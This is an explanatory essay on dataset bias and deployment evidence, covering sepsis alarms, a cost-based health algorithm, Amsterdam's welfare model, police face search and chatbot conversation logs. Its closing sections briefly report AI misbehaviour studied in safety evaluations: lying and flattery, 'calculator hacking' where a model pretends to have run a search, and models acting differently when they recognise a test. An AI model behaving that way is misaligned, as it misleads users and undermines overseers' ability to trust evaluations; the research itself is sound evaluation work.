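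For the first kind, they propose starting with the groups the model must work for. The developer finds out how the relevant cases differ between these groups, then collects enough examples to cover the variety within each. For a filter for hate speech in Portuguese, a random sample from the web would be mostly Brazilian and could miss differences between countries, such as the word *bicha*, which means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful phrases as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, despite its much smaller population. Giving extra weight to a few examples would not be enough, because it adds no new phrases.

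A test should often cover people other than the model's users. For example, doctors use software that reads X-rays, but the test should cover the variety of patients. Bergman and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets, most of them chosen at random, and found that few dataset creators approach the problem this way. Eight papers claimed that their data were diverse and four that they were representative, but only three explicitly considered groups when building the dataset.

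Even in a perfect test of this kind, people are still only objects of observation. Bergman and colleagues suggest a "ladder of representation" that runs from exclusion to tokenism, inclusion and then control by the community. Presence in a test dataset is the minimum. With more control, people could decide which errors are serious, who may use their data, and whether anyone should build the system. Some may prefer to stay out of the dataset, since a face-recognition test can only include people who let someone photograph them, which is a real burden for a community that already fears surveillance.

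*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) found that queer speakers were missing from speech datasets that their makers call diverse, even though anyone could in theory contribute to many of them. The study attributes part of the problem to conflicts between the customs of AI research and what queer communities say they want. It recommends working directly with queer speakers, because its own analysis relied on existing datasets and accounts of how they were made.

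Some researchers try to give labellers a larger role. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), 30 crowdworkers wrote about how their own identity and circumstances affected their judgements of fairness. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) asked labellers of possibly hateful posts to draw on their own lives, and several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The paper warns that this emotional work burdens them. Drawing on personal experience may produce better-informed labels, but the researchers still choose the question, so labellers do not have full control.

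### Better data or more power

Many technical researchers regard dataset bias as a problem of sampling and labelling. In their view, if a dataset leaves out Ethiopian faces or traditional Catholics' opinions, the solution is to add them. If they are right, errors should shrink as developers recruit more suitable people, and the main obstacle should be cost. Several findings support this view. IBM reported far fewer errors on women with darker skin after it collected more varied photographs, and curators in Zhao and colleagues' study often said they could have done better with more money. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting labellers by culture as well as by age, gender and ethnicity.

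Others think that talk of bias hides the question of who has the power to define the data. Denton and colleagues warn that collecting more data from people already under heavy surveillance can be another way to dominate them. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a similar point, citing the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's question about what it means to be included, and so easier to identify, in an unjust society. If this view is right, gaps will persist wherever the people affected have no influence over the client, even if fixing the gaps is affordable, and better data will make some systems more harmful.

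The strongest support for the second prediction comes from cases where nobody is missing from the data. Sambasivan and colleagues describe Indian cities that made sanitation workers, many of them Dalits (the most oppressed group under the caste system), carry trackers with microphones, cameras and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet for fear of the camera. Perfectly representative data would not have made the trackers less intrusive. Bergman and colleagues note that predictive policing systems in the United States contain too much data about African American communities.

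The evidence on why gaps persist is more ambiguous. One curator in Zhao and colleagues' study described clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1% of customers. Gaps may persist because clients, rather than the people affected, control how the dataset is made, or because clients think the improvement costs too much. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same budget to a client and to the people affected, let each write the categories and instructions for a dataset, and compare the errors of the resulting models.

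The two views partly address different questions. If the deployment context is described correctly, better sampling and labelling can make a dataset suit it. But the developer or client usually writes that description, including the system's purpose and the errors it may make. A dataset of sanitation workers' movements could suit its stated purpose of measuring efficiency very well, but the workers could still object that nobody asked them whether the city should measure it.

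## What happened when systems were put to use

The errors a system makes in daily use involve the people it is meant for and the local equipment and staff. Records of those errors are therefore direct evidence about the fourth claim, that a model's mistakes are acceptable for each group affected. They can also reveal a bad label or a badly chosen threshold (the score above which the system raises an alert), which comparing inputs does not. But using a system also changes what gets recorded, so these records are harder to interpret than experimental results.

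### A sepsis alarm before and after local tuning

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported, where guessing gives 0.5. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich (2021) in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is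 lacking in predictive power*.

Epic disputed the findings, partly over the label. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient fell ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alarm that relies on the order may come too late to help. Results also varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

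In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran in the background on the same patients. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time staff ordered a test for infection and gave antibiotics.

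| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and its results were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests, so the model transferred well. But each site had supplied some of the data, and the study could not show how an untuned version would have performed. A hospital also cannot use another hospital's threshold. For example, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

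The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% figure excludes them, so the model gave warning of at most about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

A lower AUC also does not necessarily mean that the training data suited a site less well. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all patients went home from that department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. A health system with many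 short visits will get a higher AUC from the same model. This probably explains some of the difference between MetroHealth's higher AUC and Michigan's, since the median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and 22 hours at Michigan.

Dutta and colleagues also compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for the definition used in research, 0.94 for the one used in hospital quality reports and 0.85 for the one used in public health statistics. A vendor could therefore advertise an AUC of 0.94 for the same model that a critic reports as 0.85.

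### The cost of care as a measure of illness

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. The makers of one widely used program described its goal as predicting those needs, but trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost in the following year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

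The program underestimated how ill Black patients were, although it looked fair when judged by its own label, the cost of care. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, perhaps because Black patients found it harder to reach a doctor, trusted doctors less or received worse treatment. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore have underestimated how ill they were.

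To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

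Since nothing else changed, the label must have caused the difference. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have solved the problem, because their costs would also have been low relative to how ill they were.

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, using illnesses recorded in the year the program was meant to predict. That information isn't available when a prediction is made, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to the share a new label can produce.

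The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758. But a count of illnesses is also a proxy, because it includes only what doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap was larger. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at test results and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

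### A fairness correction that reversed in live use

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications for mistakes and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city built a model, Smart Check, to do this screening using 15 facts about each applicant, not including gender or ethnicity. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. In its public register, it listed "equivalence" as an advantage of the planned pilot, citing its own analysis of bias. A council of welfare recipients that the city consulted was sharply critical, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

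Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, and the city ran tests on the real data on the newsroom's behalf. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) gives the results. The city had trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement.

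In a first test, the city applied the model to about a year of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias by the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' own errors fell more often on women and, if anything, on Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their bias.

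The city then changed the weights of its training examples. Western applicants labelled worth investigating counted for more, and so did non-Western applicants labelled not worth investigating. The opposite combinations counted for less. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. (The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.)

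From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but those prompted by the model were hardly more likely to find a problem than those prompted by caseworkers. In November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

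The excess of investigations probably came from the threshold, as Lighthouse Reports argues. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Suppose half the cases in the training data are worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 there means a 56% chance that a case is worth investigating. If only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%. The difference comes from the dataset, but the city could have compensated by raising the threshold.

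The reversed bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports treats it as separate from the threshold, but a gap between groups can change when the threshold does, so the two may be connected. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from earlier ones, or investigators may have judged them differently. The pilot lasted only three months, so the reversal may also be partly due to chance. Because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city had no comparison from the same months to help rule out any of these explanations.

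### The threshold in a police face search

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned tests of the search algorithm, which the company Cognitec supplies. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes the tests in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 people, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

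The algorithm ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. How often it correctly returned no match for people who were not in the database depended on the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | False match, White women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
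| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

A false match can make a suspect of someone in the database, usually someone of the same group as the person in the picture. In its *Summary* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged such errors only "in a limited set of circumstances" at the setting police use. It also reported that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. If this figure comes from the same test, the threshold must be around 0.8 or lower. Black women had a false match in at least a tenth of searches at such thresholds, so the "limited set of circumstances" may include ordinary use.

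Wilding and Boffey (2025), in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold. The chiefs reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of correct matches. Either most of the matches that police lost were false, or the police pictures were much worse than the laboratory's. Following up a random sample of the lost matches would have helped to show which.

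The test differed from police work in other ways. A database of 19 million photographs gives about 100 times as many chances of a false match as the test database did at the same threshold. Whom police search for also matters. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women were 37% of the people wrongly listed first. Their share fell to 9% when the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests, and the laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But 9% was still well above Black women's share of those arrests, which was about 1%. Some of that gap arises because Black women made up a sixth of the test database, far more than in a real one.

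The laboratory tested only the finished algorithm, so its results don't show whether Cognitec's training data lacked Black women. Cognitec told Biometric Update that police were using an old version and that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Whatever caused the bias, it could have affected far fewer people if police had kept the higher threshold.

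The Home Office relied on trained staff to catch false matches. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches. Some users had also submitted blurred pictures or pictures of several faces.

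### Outcomes for people the system did not select

Amsterdam could calculate its measure of fairness from the flagged applications alone. It would have had to investigate people the model cleared to learn how many problems the model missed. The sepsis studies have a similar gap, because their definition of sepsis requires treatment with antibiotics and so omits anyone whose sepsis staff never treated. Wilding and Boffey found that police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

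Checking a random sample of unselected cases supplies the missing data. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications from established residents and 1,000 from recent arrivals. Its model flags 100 applications in each group, and investigators find errors in 40 of each 100. On this evidence, the model treats the groups identically. The office then investigates a random 200 of the 900 unflagged applications in each group.

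| | Established residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among flagged applications | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Errors in the random check | 4 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Estimated errors missed, of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Share of all errors that the model finds | 69% | 31% |

The model is much worse at finding errors among recent arrivals. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the errors missed are about 5 to 45 and 56 to 135. The office can also compare the model with picking applications at random. About 6% of applications picked from the first group would contain errors, and about 13% from the second, compared with 40% of those the model flagged.

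The drawback is that the office investigates 376 people who made no error. It can reduce the harm to them by making reinvestigation carry no consequences, as Amsterdam did in its first test. Investigators should not know which applications the model flagged, or they may look harder at those. A random check corrects only for bias in who gets investigated, so if investigators judge recent arrivals more strictly, some of the 20 errors will not be real.

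A second kind of random choice, between the model and caseworkers, would have preserved the comparison that Amsterdam lost. If a city assigns half of its new applications to the model and half to caseworkers at random, the two groups of applicants will differ only by chance, and any change in the economy or the rules will affect both.

Even very large studies can have too little data on small groups. Dutta and colleagues studied nearly 200,000 visits, but only 2,268 were by patients in the category "multiracial or other", and only 36 of those involved sepsis. On a measure of how well the model's alerts pick out real cases, the 95% interval was 0.09 to 0.32 for this group and 0.22 to 0.25 for White patients. The model could have performed much worse or somewhat better for the smaller group than for White patients.

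### How decisions and staff change the records

Selective outcomes do more damage if they become training data. Suppose the rural clinic from the blood-marker example starts using the marker to decide who gets a diagnostic test. It finds the 20 ill patients among the 200 with a raised marker, but not the 16 among the other 800. In its records, every ill patient now has a raised marker, when in fact only 56% do. A model retrained on these records would give patients without a raised marker a risk of zero, so the clinic would have even less reason to test them the following year. If the clinic also tests 200 of the 800 at random, it should find about four ill patients, which is enough to reveal the mistake.

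These records would pass a comparison with the clinic's own patients because they come from those patients. Once a system has been making decisions in a setting, data from that setting are therefore weaker evidence that the dataset is unbiased.

How staff respond to an alert can make it look more or less accurate than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a test for infection. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so responding to the alert can make it look correct. But if early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition, and a useful alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was about as common after the new version arrived as before. They also point out that the old version had been raising alerts in the same way, so staff had less reason to change their habits. This is reassuring, though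 the two effects could cancel each other out in the overall sepsis rate.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem with a silent test, in which their model scored every patient for more than five months but clinicians did not see the scores. They could then measure how well the model predicted sepsis before staff suspected it. With the research definition, excluding scores given after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but excluding those given after the first lactic acid test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. For some patients, then, the model probably detected sepsis only after a doctor already suspected it.

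A silent test cannot show what staff will do with an alert. Where people are supposed to correct a system's errors, someone has to measure whether they do. In the health-cost study, doctors reviewed patients with above-average scores before deciding whom to enroll, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

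### Deciding which part was at fault

If the scores have been kept, an analyst can easily test whether the threshold caused the problem by recalculating the errors at other thresholds, as the National Physical Laboratory did. If another threshold gives acceptable errors for every group, changing to it may be enough. To test the label, an analyst needs a second measure of what the system is supposed to predict, such as illnesses as well as costs. To test whether staff are responsible, an analyst can compare their decisions with those based on the scores alone.

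Showing that the dataset caused a model's poor performance requires retraining the model on different data while keeping the label, threshold and way of working the same. None of the four cases includes exactly this test. Epic's second version did better than the first, but it was a different type of model, Epic had addressed problems with the old inputs and labels, and hospitals had tuned it locally. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. A hospital could isolate the effect of local data by running a tuned and an untuned copy on the same patients without showing staff the predictions. If the tuned copy does much better, the original data did not suit the hospital. If both do badly, the inputs may lack the necessary information, or the label may be wrong.

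### Monitoring after release

Dutta and colleagues calculated their model's AUC for every week of the study and found no decline. This is evidence for the fifth claim, that a system continues to suit its context, but it covers less than six months, during which the settings did not change.

Monitoring also depends on who learns of a problem. The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 (Jones, parliamentary answer *Police*, 2026), but the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard of the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Police make about 25,000 searches a month, so they probably made hundreds of thousands in the meantime. By contrast, Essex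 Police paused its use of another system, live facial recognition, before the ICO's audit, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

On 4 November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, the Home Office announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. It has also bought a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm and says police can use the new one at settings with "no significant demographic variation". This is only a modest assurance, because a test with a few hundred subjects can miss real differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm had a false match in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women, and the laboratory did not consider differences of that size statistically significant. To find out whether such a difference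 is real, police would have to record search outcomes by group, including the matches that officers reject.

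## Logs of real use as evidence for general-purpose models

The five claims are hard even to state for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model has no single deployment context when its developer builds it. The same model may later draft letters, write code and sort job applications for companies unknown to the developer. Developers also seldom publish the training data. Even if they did, the data would not show how the model behaves, because after the model has learned from a huge collection of text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers.

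One response is to ignore the training data and check only how the model behaves in each use. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, provide some support for this view. They trained three models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. A classifier identified which model had written a passage 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Inspecting the data would not have revealed the differences between the models, but these were mostly small differences in word frequency, which may not matter to users. For six public models trained on different data, the classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, although those models also differed in design.

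Others think the data must still be open to inspection. A test of behaviour covers only the situations somebody thought to include, while the data might show that a language or profession is almost absent. A test can also mislead if its questions were in the training data. To avoid this, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used an older model that came out before their test. If a newer model's training data is undisclosed, an outsider can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memory.

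Even someone who checks only a model's behaviour needs test data that suit the context where it is used. For a chatbot, the obvious source is a log of real conversations.

### Seven logs and seven kinds of user

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) examines how much such logs differ, using 50,000 English conversations from each of seven public collections.

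| Collection | Where the conversations come from |
|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | People who used a free chatbot in 2023–24 and agreed to publication |
| WildChat-4.8M | The same service, continued to July 2025 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors in 2023 to a chatbot demonstration and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models |
| Arena 140K | People who voted between anonymous models on the same site in 2025 |
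| ShareChat | People who published links to their chats with five commercial chatbots |
| ShareGPT | People who shared their ChatGPT histories on a website |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, some of whom had instructions to provoke harmful answers |

The researchers then repeated an experiment that others had done with image collections by training a classifier to identify which collection each conversation came from. They hid the chatbot's answers, removed duplicates, and deleted known markers, such as the placeholders that one collection uses for people's names. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It correctly identified 86% of the crowdworkers' conversations but only 26% of those from the larger WildChat collection, which it often confused with the smaller WildChat collection. Conversations from these two collections, which come from the same service,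 could still be told apart 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a comparison of three collections, accuracy was 72.5% with all the user's messages, 68.8% with only the first message, and 38.8% with only the number of messages and words. The last figure is not much better than guessing, so most of the evidence was in what people wrote and how they wrote it.

Collections can still differ after they are matched to have the same mix of topics. Suh and Chang tested this on three pairs of collections. They had an AI model label each conversation by what the user wanted done, its topic and how later requests related to earlier ones. For each pair, they selected subsets that matched on these categories and on length. The classifier's accuracy at telling the collections apart fell by only 3 to 6 points, from 79–86% to 75–83%. When they instead matched the collections on the classifier's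 scores, most of the differences in categories disappeared. The classifier had therefore learned much of what the categories describe, along with other differences.

Some of those other differences may still be about topics. There were only nine broad topics, so a collection full of questions about mobile phones could match one full of questions about programming, since both count as technology. The researchers also matched the share of each category separately rather than in combination, and matched only the averages for length. The result shows that matching topic shares are weak evidence that two logs are alike, though the remaining differences may still be easy to describe.

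All seven collections record real conversations, but none is a sample of real use in general. People who publish a chat probably choose an interesting one, and visitors to a comparison site may write questions to expose the models' mistakes. A developer who tests a homework helper on WildChat has evidence about people who sought out a free chatbot, not about schoolchildren. Suh and Chang do not identify any collection as representative, and they could not do so with their method, which measures only how much the collections differ from each other. The developer would need some messages from the homework helper's users to find out which log most resembles them.

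With such a sample, a classifier can also help choose training data. Suh and Chang treated each of seven collections in turn as the target and used a classifier to pick the most similar conversations from the other six. Models trained on these conversations predicted the target users' words better than models trained on the same number of random conversations. For three of the seven targets, they also did better than models trained on twice as many random conversations.

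### From single sentences to simulated users

Early tests of bias in language models used isolated sentences instead of conversations. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, pairs a stereotype about one group with the same sentence about another group and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. In *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues (2024) objected that many such sentences lack the context needed to judge them. For example, a statement that men are better than women at physical labour is biased in a discussion of whom to hire but may be a neutral observation in one about biology.

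To measure the problem, the researchers used an AI model to write 35 versions of each sentence with added details, then calculated how much the details changed the average probability of the sentence's words. They considered a sentence unreliable if the change was large. Of the five benchmarks they scored, a collection of Reddit comments was the most reliable, at 0.76, and CrowS-Pairs the least, at 0.57. But the formula as printed gives higher scores to sentences that change more, the opposite of what the researchers intended, so the ranking could be reversed. The human check is also weak. The score had a correlation of 0.65 with average ratings of 500 sentences, but the raters were the researchers themselves, and they agreed only slightly with one another. The objection to the sentences does not depend on the score, since anyone can read them and see what is missing.

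Later tests supply the context by giving the model a task and a user to talk to. Because real users are expensive, a second language model usually plays the user. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, then had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying and flattery. Sessions like these can help compare two models, but unless they resemble real use, they don't predict how often real users will be misled.

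Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real people, using an assistant that handles returns and orders for an online shop. They chose 18 tasks that varied in how often the assistant succeeded with a simulated user, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the assistant succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed. Part of the second difference is probably due to chance, because the researchers selected tasks that the assistant had failed five times out of five, which can happen even when it has a modest chance of success.

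The differences between groups are harder to dismiss. The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who ran only the simulation would have had one set of figures for everyone and would not have seen the gap. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

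Simulated users differ from people in other ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which raised assistants' success rates above those with real users. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer usually has a fixed goal and cannot decide against buying. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) shows that matching average behaviour is not enough, because a simulator can object to the assistant as often as people do overall, yet fail to object more when the assistant behaves differently. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sorts behaviours into clusters and compares how common each cluster is among real and simulated users, much as a developer would compare a dataset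 with a reference sample.

Even when the simulator is trained on real conversations, the choice of log matters. Suh and Chang trained one simulated user on each of their seven collections, and each simulated user brought the same 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems to two assistants. The table shows the results for mathematics, with 90% intervals for the difference.

| Log used to train the simulated user | Larger assistant | Smaller assistant | Difference, in points |
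|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 9.6% | 10.0% | −0.4 ± 2.6 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.4 ± 3.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18.2% | 17.6% | 0.6 ± 3.7 |
| Arena 140K | 13.0% | 12.4% | 0.6 ± 2.8 |
| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% | 4.8 ± 4.5 |
| ShareGPT | 24.8% | 14.4% | 10.4 ± 4.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 12.6% | 9.8% | 2.8 ± 3.4 |

The success rates are low partly because the simulated users had to reveal each problem in short messages instead of copying it out. The larger assistant's rate varied nearly threefold between logs. A developer using WildChat-1M would conclude that the two assistants were equally good at mathematics, while one using ShareGPT would conclude that the larger was clearly better. No log showed the smaller assistant to be clearly better, and the larger one was ahead on the programming problems with all seven. The choice of log therefore affected the size of the advantage more than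 its direction. Repeating a test with simulated users from several logs would show whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

### Forecasts from a developer's own conversations

A company with a popular chatbot can test a new model on its own users' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

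1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Use another AI model to count the answers that show each kind of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

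The simulation used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that provoked misbehaviour in earlier models. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremist content, which the prompts did not elicit from any of the models. Across all kinds of misbehaviour with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

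Predicted and actual frequencies had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast can get a high correlation just by separating the common from the rare. A stricter test compares the simulation with the assumption that frequencies will not change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. Among the 11 categories whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

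The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For a model that uses tools, matching the context therefore requires a realistic test set-up as well as a good sample of conversations.

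Using real conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. An AI classifier labelled at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated deployments as tests at a rate close to that for real conversations.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and all traffic from other companies' products that connect to the model. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of ChatGPT's use and provide little evidence about a hiring tool built on the same model.

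### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers generally cannot repeat such a study because the conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. They can check whether the company recorded its forecasts before it looked at the results. Williams and colleagues registered theirs publicly in March 2026, revised them in April after GPT-5.4's release but before examining the outcomes, and later disclosed two corrections that made their method look worse. Registering forecasts publicly makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. But both the forecasts and the results come from OpenAI's own counts, which outsiders can't check.

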